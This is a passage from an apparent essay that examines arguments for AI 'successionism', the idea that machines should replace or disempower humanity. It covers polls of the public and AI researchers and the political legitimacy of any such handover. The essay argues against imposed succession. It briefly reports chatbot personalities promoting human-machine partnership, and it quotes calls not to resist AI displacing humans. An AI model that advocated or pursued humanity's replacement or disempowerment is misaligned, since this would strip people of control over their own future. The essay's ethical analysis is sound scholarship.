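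The step to AI is less secure, because it isn't obvious that anything could be above us as we are above other animals. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes Faggella's description of a successor "above man as man is above rodents" in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares a common view of moral status to a fuel gauge that already reads full for human beings. On that view, a cleverer being wouldn't matter more than we do, just as a physicist doesn't matter more than a bus driver. He also considers the opposite view, that a being could outrank us by having much more of whatever gives us our status. Classical utilitarians would find this natural, since they base moral status on the capacity for pleasure.

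In *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, Vaccari (2019) argues that claims about the greater goods of posthuman life need a standard of value that humans and posthumans share. Vaccari thinks attempts to provide one fail, leaving posthumanity as an idea "with no moral force". This may be too strong, since a child can have good reason to believe that adults enjoy things she doesn't yet understand. But she can watch adults and will become one herself, while a human can't watch the successor Faggella describes and won't become it.

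Horseshoe crabs are still here, which is a problem for his conclusion. More intelligent creatures arrived without replacing them, so the comparison supports having humans as well as crabs, and perhaps AI as well as humans, but not AI instead of humans. This is only limited comfort for a critic of AI, because the crabs now survive on terms that humans set. People catch them for bait, and drug companies drain some of their blood to test medicines for contamination.

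Faggella once wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be a "dumbass ending for earth life". This suggests that the only options are to replace humanity soon or keep it exactly as it is forever. People could also keep learning and changing for a very long time, with or without machines alongside them.

### What each argument has to assume

These arguments rest on different assumptions, so an objection that defeats one may not affect another. Sutton and Verdon both assume that history has a direction and that this direction is good. Faggella could accept that evolution has no direction, as long as people can now choose where to take it.

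Faggella and Verdon both need machine successors to be conscious, because Faggella wants them to carry on consciousness and Verdon wants it to spread to the stars. Verdon expects any sufficiently advanced intelligence to be conscious and thinks that minds without consciousness, or "zombies", would lose out to conscious ones. He gives no evidence for this, and Bostrom feared that competition might favor the zombies instead. Sutton's argument is about intelligence and design, so it would be no stronger or weaker if machines felt nothing.

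For their arguments to justify human extinction, Sutton, Verdon and Faggella would also have to show that better minds should replace existing ones. In each of their examples (Sutton's stars, Verdon's forks and Faggella's crabs), something new appeared while something older survived.

### Power, knowledge and what people care about

"Progress" can mean at least three things. One is greater power, such as the ability to move mountains or reach other stars. Another is greater knowledge. A third is more of the goods people care about, such as health, friendship, freedom, music and not being afraid. These often increase together, so it is easy to measure one and assume that the others have increased too.

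An earlier set of slides by Sutton lists milestones in the development of life on Earth, from the first replicators through sexual reproduction, nervous systems, language, farming and the industrial revolution to computers and superintelligence. Culture appears once, between humans and language. The list omits the abolition of slavery and the first song. It works as a list of growing capabilities, but nobody could use it to judge whether life was getting better.

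Farming, which Sutton dates to 10,000 years ago, greatly increased human power, but for a long time it probably made many lives worse. It fed far more people than hunting and gathering did, and cities and writing grew out of it. In many places, though, the skeletons of early farmers are shorter and show more disease than those of the hunter-gatherers before them.

A successionist can reply that the record since then is very good. In 1800, around four in ten children died before the age of five, and fewer than one in twenty-five do now. That decline came from the growth in knowledge and power that critics distrust. It is the best evidence for trusting progress, but it happened because parents, doctors and governments wanted children to live and used new knowledge to save them. Similar knowledge also produced nerve gas. If nobody remained who cared about the things people value, including children's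 lives, there would be little reason to expect more power to produce more of them.

A machine civilisation could spread around a thousand stars, complete physics, design its own engineers and waste hardly any starlight. Yet none of its members might have a friend, hum a tune or mind being switched off. Such a civilisation would score very well by Verdon's measure and would be a triumph of Sutton's age of design. Faggella would call it a failure if none of its members were conscious, so his vision at least includes a test that it could fail.

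There are better reasons than progress for handing power to machines. One, given in an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is that AIs will probably be more virtuous than people and better at making decisions, particularly when events are moving very fast. The essay's proposal is for AIs that are open to moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them. The predictions are doubtful, and wisdom alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. But they at least concern whether machines would use their power well, which nobody can learn from the history of the stars.

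### Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton gave Patel a separate argument that succession will happen whatever people think of it. He said that no government or organisation can speak for humanity as a whole, and that people disagree about how the world should be run. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

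The middle two claims look much safer than the others. The first is true, but people don't need to agree about everything to stop one thing. In 1987, governments that disagreed about almost everything else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. AI is a harder case because it is far more profitable than a refrigerator coolant and much easier to copy than a bomb. Still, these examples show that stopping it would be difficult but not impossible.

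Sutton's last claim is plausible when the difference in intelligence is enormous, as between people and other animals, but it is much less reliable among people. The physicists at Los Alamos were probably more intelligent than the politicians they worked for, but the politicians decided where to drop the bomb. Power also depends on law, property, loyalty and control of the electricity supply. A machine far more intelligent than us might overcome all of these, but the outcome would depend partly on what people had connected it to and what aims they had given it.

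Even if all four claims are true, they don't show that machines will replace humanity. Sutton's conclusion is succession to AI "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". The second possibility is transhumanism, and everyone alive today might survive it.

Even if nobody could stop machines from taking over, that wouldn't make it good. Everybody dies eventually, and doctors still treat patients. People would have no duty to prevent an unavoidable takeover, but they also couldn't have a duty to bring it about, since it would happen anyway. They might still be able to influence when it happened and what the machines were like. Sutton accepts that some forms of succession would be much worse than others, so even on his view people could still argue about which form it should take.

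Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, whom Kulveit quotes, think the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. A company with competitors has reason to take this argument seriously, but so does each of its competitors, and if they all act on it, they create the race that each describes as unavoidable.

Sutton also told Patel that it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, since people want different things and will fight about it. He advised people to work on their own families and goals, and not to feel entitled to the future because they were here first. He thought it very important for change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

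This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's other remarks. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist succession. The change can't be both voluntary and inevitable, because people can refuse a voluntary change. Perhaps Sutton means that power will shift gradually to the machines without anyone being forced. But a shopkeeper can lose her business when a new road draws her customers away, even though nobody robbed her, and she might reasonably have wanted a say in where the road went.

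Sutton asked Patel whether he was thinking of humans as Neanderthals who give rise to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were mostly our cousins rather than our ancestors. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into their territory, and about 2% of the DNA of most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa comes from them. The example helps Sutton's critics more than it helps Sutton, because the Neanderthals vanished even though the newcomers may not have intended any harm.

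### The charge of eugenics

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that visions like these go further than twentieth-century eugenics. The eugenicists wanted some human groups to dominate the others, whereas transhumanists want a new species to take over. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for plans to eliminate biology altogether, either by uploading human minds or by building separate AIs to replace us. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated before saying yes when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. He doesn't count as a digital eugenicist, because he wants to keep his body and transform it.

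Some of the comparison with eugenics is accurate. Eugenicists ranked people by traits such as intelligence, claimed that science supported the ranking, and wanted to help evolution along. Faggella also ranks lives, and Verdon also claims that science supports his view. Both movements expect those ranked lower to make way for the sake of the future. According to Torres, Lanier told Vox that some people who work in AI think having a "bio baby" is unethical because it would distract them from their commitment to the AI of the future.

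But eugenics was mainly something governments did to people. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them poor, disabled or in institutions, and the Nazis went on to murder disabled patients. A man who uploads his own mind does none of this to anyone else, even if he is wrong to think he will survive. Calling him a eugenicist makes the word nearly useless. Successionists also don't usually rank some human groups above others, and in the purest version of their view, machines replace everyone, including the most gifted people.

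The charge of eugenics fits best where someone would select people or override their choices. The biologist at Faggella's symposium who expected only a select group of humans to merge with AI and survive was describing something very close to eugenics. A government that discouraged births to make room for machines would also be practicing something very close to it. The charge fits Sutton badly when he insists on voluntary change, but much better when he tells people not to resist. Successionists make their own accusation when they compare loyalty to humanity with racism. Whether that comparison or Torres's comparison of successionism with eugenics is fair depends on what people would actually do to others.

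### Why people find the idea attractive

The arguments from progress look weak, yet clever people accept them. Adam Kirsch's Atlantic article *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* describes a "revolt against humanity" with two very different wings. Radical environmentalists think humans are destroying nature and that the world would be better off without us. Transhumanists expect science and technology to produce minds that are no longer human, and they admire both, while the environmentalists blame them. Both groups look forward to a world from which we have disappeared, "and rightfully so".

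Kirsch thinks this appeals to people who trust science but also want an absolute moral purpose. They can improve the planet, or even the universe, but only if humanity gives up its existence. He calls this a logic of sacrifice, in which "we give our life meaning by giving it up". Kurzweil, for example, expects ordinary matter to turn into sublime forms of intelligence and calls this the universe's "ultimate destiny", which Kirsch finds an odd phrase for a scientific materialist. Kirsch adds that prophecies can change the world without coming true, as early Christian predictions of the end of the world did.

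Kirsch's account fits Faggella's picture of humanity as a torch-bearer very well, but it fits less well with transhumanists who mainly want to live longer, since someone who hopes to live to 170 isn't sacrificing much.

Kulveit's explanation is more psychological. He sets aside whether successionism is true and asks why it would spread. Many people who build AI have heard that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to see themselves as good people. They may be sad about becoming obsolete, frightened of extinction and anxious not to end up on the wrong side of history. They have also grown up with centuries of evidence that technology makes life better. The conflict between these thoughts is uncomfortable, and people are drawn to ideas that relieve it. Successionism lets AI engineers see themselves as heroes on the right side of history, working towards a good future.

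According to Kulveit, an ideology that justifies replacing humanity can develop without anyone designing it. People combine existing ideas, such as guilt about the environment, the fight against prejudice, and the comparison of machines to children, and the most comforting combinations spread. AI systems may now help them spread, since some chatbot personalities claim to be conscious and talk about human-machine partnership, and users pass these ideas on.

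None of this shows that successionism is false. A passenger may believe his plane will land safely because he can't bear to think otherwise, and he will very probably be right. One reader objected that Kulveit was analysing his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety, who also get to be heroes at the most important moment in history. Kulveit replied that readers tend to miss the point of such an explanation without a case study, but he accepted that he could have used several, and said he also had notes on the spread of doom-laden ideas. He lists some direct counter-arguments in an appendix. One is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some handover might be good one day, then behave as if they had shown that the handover we are likely to get would be good.

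His explanation does affect how much weight to give the believers' enthusiasm. If AI engineers would find successionism comforting whether or not it was true, applause from a room of them is poor evidence for it. People who don't want to be replaced have a motive too, so their dislike of the idea isn't neutral evidence either.

Kulveit doesn't think awareness of these pressures is enough, and he wants people to develop attractive pro-human ideologies. Samuel's Vox article similarly calls for "a new humanism". Kulveit also warns against relying on the claim that AI isn't very capable, since that defence gets weaker with every new model. He expects the discomfort to be greatest among people closest to the development of AI, so successionism should be more common among them than among the general public, which surveys could test.

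## What the public and AI researchers say

A pollster could test Kulveit's prediction by describing a world in which machines have replaced humanity and asking both AI engineers and the public whether it would be good. Pollsters have mostly asked other questions, such as whether AI is dangerous or developing too fast. The answers are of limited use for judging successionism, because someone who dreads a machine takeover and someone who looks forward to one may both think it likely.

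### Polls on superintelligence

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about AI. According to Fortune (2026), his post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among people who had just learned that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction.

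Most Americans in a Politico poll thought AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) seems to describe the same poll and puts the share who saw at least a moderate risk at about two-thirds. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm other people.

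Few Americans seem to want AI abolished. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development down but not stop it.

The poll closest to the question of replacement appeared just before the November elections. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which most successionists want them to build. But voters could have opposed it for reasons other than replacement, such as fear for their jobs or distrust of the companies. Faggella could also object that these voters were probably imagining a hostile machine rather than a worthy successor.

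Coxon's post can't explain all of this worry. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought such AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Majorities accepted the benefits as good reasons to develop it and the risks as good reasons not to. People who scored high on a test of AI knowledge were even more likely to accept the risks as good reasons not to develop it. This counts a little against the reply that people would welcome machine successors if they understood them better. However, someone can know a lot about AI without having heard the case for succession.

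People also disagree about why respondents gave hostile answers, and the polls don't show which explanation is right. Some observers blame AI executives for boasting about how dangerous their products are, and point out that Chinese opinion is much more favourable. Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, thinks Americans have a "largely inarticulate intuition" that widespread AI is incompatible with a free society, and that long experience of freedom has made them more suspicious than the Chinese.

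### Creativity and human relationships

Pollsters have asked more directly about the cultural side of the critique. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults between 9 and 15 June 2025 about whether AI would make people better or worse at several things. Half expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected it to make them better. For thinking creatively, 53% expected people to get worse and 16% better. Opinion was more evenly divided on solving problems, with 38% expecting people to get worse and 29% better. Between 16% and 20% weren't sure, depending on the question.

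These worries are about living people, so they fit the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* better than they fit the objections to extinction. They are also predictions, and the people who make them may not act on them. Someone who expects AI to dull human creativity may still prefer an AI's poem to a poet's, as the readers in the blind tests did.

Elon University in North Carolina asked technology experts a broader question for its report *Being Human in 2035*. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*, the university asked whether people's deepening dependence on AI would have "changed being human for better or worse" by 2035. Half of the experts expected roughly equal changes for better and worse, 23% expected mostly changes for the worse, and 16% expected mostly changes for the better. More experts expected harm than improvement in nine of the twelve human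 traits the university listed, including empathy, mental wellbeing and the sense of identity and purpose. Creativity was one of the three exceptions, so these experts were more hopeful about it than the public.

The university's percentages describe only the invited experts who replied. Their essays are more informative. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, one contributor, writing from religious faith, traced the idea that AI can replace humans to a mistaken view of what a human being is. For the next study, the university asked how people might "embrace, resist and/or struggle with" AI. In a published reply, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that resilience efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct, and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

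### How bad people think human extinction would be

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but the majority is smaller than one might expect. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143 how they would regard human extinction within the next 100 years. Across the samples, 66% to 70% called it bad, 7% to 9% good, and 21% to 27% neither.

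About a third of these people did not call extinction bad, which is hard to reconcile with Torres's claim that approximately all of humanity opposes the successionists' vision. But they may not want machines to take over. Some may think animals would be better off without us, and others may think extinction wouldn't be bad because nobody would be left to be upset by it.

Coleman and colleagues also asked why extinction would be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were that all human progress would be lost, that we have a duty to protect future generations, and that people would die in pain. Moravec could answer the first by saying that machines would continue the progress, and a gentle handover might avoid the pain. The duty to future generations is harder for him to answer unless people accept machines as one of those generations, as Danaher hopes they could. Most participants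 imagined a catastrophe with great suffering, but on average they considered extinction bad even if nobody suffered.

A set of earlier experiments tested whether people think extinction is much worse than a disaster that some people survive. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's and asked participants to compare three outcomes:

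- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

In this basic version, 83% of the British sample, 88% of the American sample and 66% of a group of Oxford students ranked A best and C worst. The researchers asked the people who gave this ranking whether the difference between A and B was greater than that between B and C. Going from A to B kills four times as many people as going from B to C, so someone who thinks mainly about the victims will choose the first difference. Because people could recover from B but not from C, someone who thinks mainly about humanity's lost future will choose the second. Parfit thought the second was greater and expected most people to disagree with him.

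He was right about most people. In the British sample, only 23% of those who answered chose the second difference. The researchers then gave other participants one of four different versions of the story. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one.

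| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic story | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people think first of the victims and tend to neglect the long-term future until someone mentions it. The sterility result supports this only in Britain, because the American difference was too small to rule out chance. The version describing a wonderful future had by far the largest effect, which the researchers attribute to how good that future would be. But only that version included the statement that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever".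 Some participants may therefore have been reacting to the loss of culture rather than the loss of happiness, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The last column comes from 71 people whom the researchers recruited through effective altruist newsletters and online groups, and who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Their answers don't refute Hendrycks's fear that utilitarians in this movement would accept the end of humanity, because nothing survived in outcome C. In his AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks notes that Bostrom's former institute in Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If happy machines outlived us, only the second kind of disaster would have happened.

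The same gap limits what we can learn about successionism from all these experiments. A better test would add an outcome in which every human dies but conscious machines preserve human knowledge and live happily for millions of years. People who object to extinction mainly because it wastes a good future should find this outcome much less bad than extinction without such successors. Participants who found it almost as bad would be closer to Cohen, who wanted to keep humanity because it is ours.

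Participants might not accept such a story as written, though. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment in which 519 people were asked to imagine robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Some also read that the robots would work in places too dangerous for people, such as radioactive mines. Across the paper's experiments, people tended to deny that such robots had humanlike capacities, both because the robots weren't biological and because denying it made people more comfortable using them for unpleasant work. People who read about blissful machine successors may likewise doubt that the machines feel anything, in which case they would be rejecting a different future from the one in the story.

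### What AI researchers expect and what they want

The largest survey of AI researchers has a similar limitation. In 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. When asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5%. IFLScience reported that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave a probability above 10%.

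When Grace and her colleagues asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. Logically it should not have risen, because the general question already covers every way AI could cause the disaster. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the questions for encouraging people to see AI as an existential threat.

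The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, which many people in this debate regard very differently. It measures what researchers expect, not what they want, so Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable, could give a very high probability and be content with that outcome.

In another survey of AI researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) reported in April 2025, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Some people who know the technology well share the worry about relationships, as 47% were concerned that AI would reduce social interaction. Just over half thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed humans at most tasks. Researchers who think so may still expect humans to stay in charge of such machines.

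Only Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has estimated support for successionism itself. Hendrycks cites two of his estimates. Critch thinks about 5% of AI professionals believe AI will be fitter for survival than humans, so we should embrace this and "just go extinct like almost all species eventually do". He thinks about 10% are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally better than humans and will improve the universe by replacing us. The first group resembles Verdon, and the second resembles the utilitarians who worry Hendrycks.

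In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch explained the basis for an earlier estimate that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seemed okay with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. He had talked with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. Some saw AI systems as humanity's children. He had also met people who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, and he believed he had seen romantic relationships with AI turn people against their own species.

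A few hundred candid conversations provide some evidence, particularly on a subject that people may not discuss honestly with a pollster. But Critch didn't choose his colleagues at random or ask them all the same question, and people may be more likely to confide in someone known to be interested in the subject. His numbers don't fit together well either. If the 5% and the 10% are different people, they total 15%, which is more than the highest figure he gave in 2024.

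The true share could also be higher than he thinks, because AI professionals have a reason to keep quiet. Hendrycks mentions Michael Druggan, who expressed accelerationist opinions on X while working at xAI and soon afterwards announced that he had left the company over posts he had made there. David A. Price, whose essay on "cheerful apocalyptics" Futurism summarises, used to sort AI leaders into two camps before he noticed this third one. His essay is further evidence that such people exist, but it doesn't show how many there are.

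Critch's figures are close to the 7% to 9% of ordinary Americans and Chinese who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good. But it would be rash to conclude that AI professionals are no more successionist than anyone else, because the members of the public weren't thinking about happy machines, and accepting extinction is different from calling it good. Kulveit's prediction will remain untested until someone asks both groups the same question.

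### Wording, values and majorities

Small changes in a question can produce very different answers. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society", 63% agreed. When they asked another American sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Both results may be sincere, since it is easy to agree that something matters a great deal when you don't have to give anything up for it. A poll that asked only whether machines should replace humanity would probably find overwhelming opposition, but it wouldn't measure how much people would sacrifice to prevent it.

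Better information might not produce agreement either. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun, who is optimistic, and Roman Yampolskiy, who is not, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures, which evidence could in principle settle.

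Arguments about AI companions depended much more on values and definitions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute them, but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is the same good as comfort from a person. The dispute over machine successors is more like this one. Faggella and Bakewell could agree on what AI will be able to do by 2050 and still disagree about whether it should replace us.

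A majority can be wrong on a question of value. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. A successionist might expect later generations, human or otherwise, to see loyalty to our species much as we now see opposition to those marriages. But the people who objected wanted to control whom their neighbours married, whereas someone who tells a pollster that she doesn't want machines to replace her is talking about her own life. She may have a claim to be heard even if she is mistaken about what would be best for the universe.

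## Who has the right to decide humanity's future

A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion even if her doctor wants only what is good for her and knows that she will die without it. Something similar seems to be true in politics. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing the right answer doesn't give an expert authority over everyone else.

Doctors treat unconscious patients without permission because the patients can't give it. A successionist might say that humanity is in much the same state, since most people have never thought about machine successors, but those people could still be asked.

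### The argument from legitimacy

Spelled out, the critics' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Replacing humanity can't be undone, and it binds everyone, including people who object.
2. A choice of that kind is legitimate only if whoever makes it has an authority that the people it binds could accept.
3. No AI developer has that authority.
4. A developer can't acquire it by describing the future it plans, if that future leaves out goods that most people hold central, because nobody could justify such a future to them.
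5. So no developer has the right to replace humanity, even if the result would be good.

The first premise plainly covers extinction, but it is less clear whether it covers a handover in which people survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals when the old ones turn out badly. A country that lets machines run its railways but can change its mind has kept control in this sense. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay in which Scott Alexander would hand over much more. Once people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's, perhaps by asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". After that, people could change course only if the AI let them.

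A choice can be irreversible and bind everyone without troubling anybody. The eradication of smallpox was such a choice, but governments had voted for it in the World Health Assembly, and it took away nothing that people wanted to keep. Historians still criticise some vaccinators in South Asia for using force in the last years of the campaign, even though the vaccinators were right that smallpox should be eradicated.

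As for the third premise, the law lets a company build and sell software, and investors can vote on how the company uses its property. These rights don't cover the future of people who are neither investors nor customers. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Lin said that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI. He also explained why he didn't expect to face their anger: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Lin was candid, and he was talking about jobs rather than extinction, but anyone with a right to decide for those people would have to be accountable to them.

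The heads of the leading AI companies don't publicly claim the right to decide humanity's future. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on a dispute over whether humans should willingly step aside. Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should not trade away legitimacy or the right to govern themselves, even to become safer or more efficient, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been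 more explicit.

Only the fourth premise depends on what the successors would be like, and a developer can get round it by including music in the future he plans. The novels that Musk admires are full of art, friendship and parties. The first three premises would still apply to a future like that, and they are enough for the conclusion. The fourth adds an answer to the developer who says that people would gladly accept his authority if they saw his plans. That answer works particularly well against Faggella, who can't describe the goods he promises.

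### Consent, votes and public reason

Philosophers disagree about what makes an authority acceptable to the people under it. The strictest standard is consent, which requires that everyone bound by a choice agree to it, understand what it involves and have a decent alternative. Consent works well in a hospital, where a patient decides about her own body, but badly for decisions about a shared world, because a single person could block something everyone else needs, such as a sewer.

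Defenders of consent have often replied that people agree silently, by staying in a country and using its roads. David Hume answered in 1748 that you might as well say a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep, and can leave only by jumping into the sea, accepts the captain's rule by staying. His answer fits AI fairly well. People who let a chatbot write their emails haven't agreed that it should succeed them, and AI may soon be about as hard for them to avoid as the ship was for the man to leave.

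Democratic authorisation requires less than unanimity. People choose by a fair procedure that gives each an equal say, and the losers accept the result partly because they can try again. Succession makes both conditions hard to meet, since no electorate covers the whole Earth and there might be no next election. Thomas Jefferson thought in 1789 that even a constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living and one generation has no right to bind the next.

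The American philosopher John Rawls focused more on the reasons people give each other. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he assumed that free people will always disagree about God, morality and the purpose of life. He thought that when they settle the basic terms of living together, they should argue from reasons that others could reasonably accept without changing their religion or philosophy. He called this public reason. A Catholic politician could oppose a law because it would leave poor families without heating, but not merely because the Church condemns it.

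By this standard, successionists can't base their case on total utilitarianism or the will of the universe, because plenty of reasonable people reject both. Their opponents have to follow the same rule. Pope Leo's belief that people have dignity because God made them doesn't count as a public reason, and neither does Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics. But a woman who doesn't want to die or lose her vote can explain her objection to a stranger without any theory of the universe, so the standard is easier to meet for people who refuse to be replaced than for people who want to replace them.

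Rawls was writing about citizens of one democratic country, and he was wary of applying the same standard to the whole world. Somebody also has to judge who counts as reasonable. A utilitarian may insist that the happiness of a trillion minds is a reason anyone would accept after thinking hard enough, and it is hard to show him he is wrong without doing moral philosophy.

### Four cases

If everyone on Earth freely chose to upload, the argument from legitimacy would give very little reason to object, because nobody would have imposed anything on anyone. Torres would still call it the replacement of our species. But people have to know what they are agreeing to. If Moravec was wrong about pattern identity, eight billion people would have died in a procedure they expected to survive. They wouldn't have consented to that, just as a patient hasn't consented to an operation if her surgeon honestly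 but mistakenly told her it was a different one.

About two billion of these people would also be children. Parents make irreversible medical decisions for their children, but usually because waiting would do harm. Here parents could put off the decision until their children grew up, but they would have to stay behind to look after them.

Suppose one woman refuses. Her refusal applies only to her own brain. The others may still go, but she would soon have no one to provide services such as dentistry. They probably don't owe her their company for life, but they would owe her something, and it would be unfair to her to shut down the power station when they left.

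The second case is a world referendum in which 51% vote for succession. A simple majority rule would approve it, even though about four billion people had voted against their own replacement. After Britain voted by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union, the losing side could still campaign to rejoin, but nobody could campaign to bring humanity back. Democracies already prevent a bare majority from changing a few things. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would remove the protection of human dignity or abolish democracy, no matter how many members of parliament support them.

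Even a very high voting threshold would leave many people who had not agreed to be replaced by machines. If 99% voted in favour, the remaining 1% would be about 83 million people, roughly the population of Germany. The majority could reasonably decide for themselves and leave the others enough land and energy to go on living, but humanity would then have divided, and machines would have replaced only the people who wanted it.

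Critics of succession should find it harder to object if humanity ends because people freely stop having children. Nobody has a duty to have a baby, and a couple who decide against it aren't deciding for anyone else. If every couple made the same decision, humanity would end without anyone exceeding their rights, and there would be no law or policy to justify. So the argument from legitimacy doesn't apply to every way humanity might end. Anyone who thinks this ending would be terrible needs a different reason, such as Scheffler's point that much of our work depends on later generations, or Cohen's wish to keep what is valuable.

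Dying out through low birth rates would also take a long time. In 2024 South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.75 children per woman, and a population needs around 2.1 to stay steady. If the whole world had South Korea's rate, each generation would be a little over a third the size of the one before, and the last person would be born in about 22 generations, or between six and seven centuries. People would have many chances to change their minds, and groups like the Amish, who have large families, would probably never join in. The case looks different if a company designs AI companions so that users lose interest in each other. Kulveit and colleagues warn that machines could shape what people want, which would cast doubt on how freely anyone had chosen.

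In the last case, engineers invent an implant that triples a person's memory, and the law leaves everyone free to refuse it. Within ten years, law firms hire only people who have one, and then schools start to assume that students do too. Everyone who bought an implant consented to it, but nobody voted on the changes that followed. Professional cyclists in the 1990s were similarly free to race without the blood-boosting drug EPO, but those who did mostly lost to riders who took it.

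Sport chose a ban, which makes sense in a race, where all that matters is who is faster, but a ban on the implant would hurt people with dementia. Public reason would support a more modest rule, under which people who refuse the implant keep their vote, their access to the courts and some way of earning a living. Most countries already require employers to make allowances for disabled workers, so the idea isn't fanciful. Torres, who doubts that coexistence would last, would expect such protections to disappear once enhanced people ran the economy. This is the most realistic of the four cases and the one that simple consent handles worst, because each purchase can be voluntary while the alternatives get steadily worse.

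### Objections

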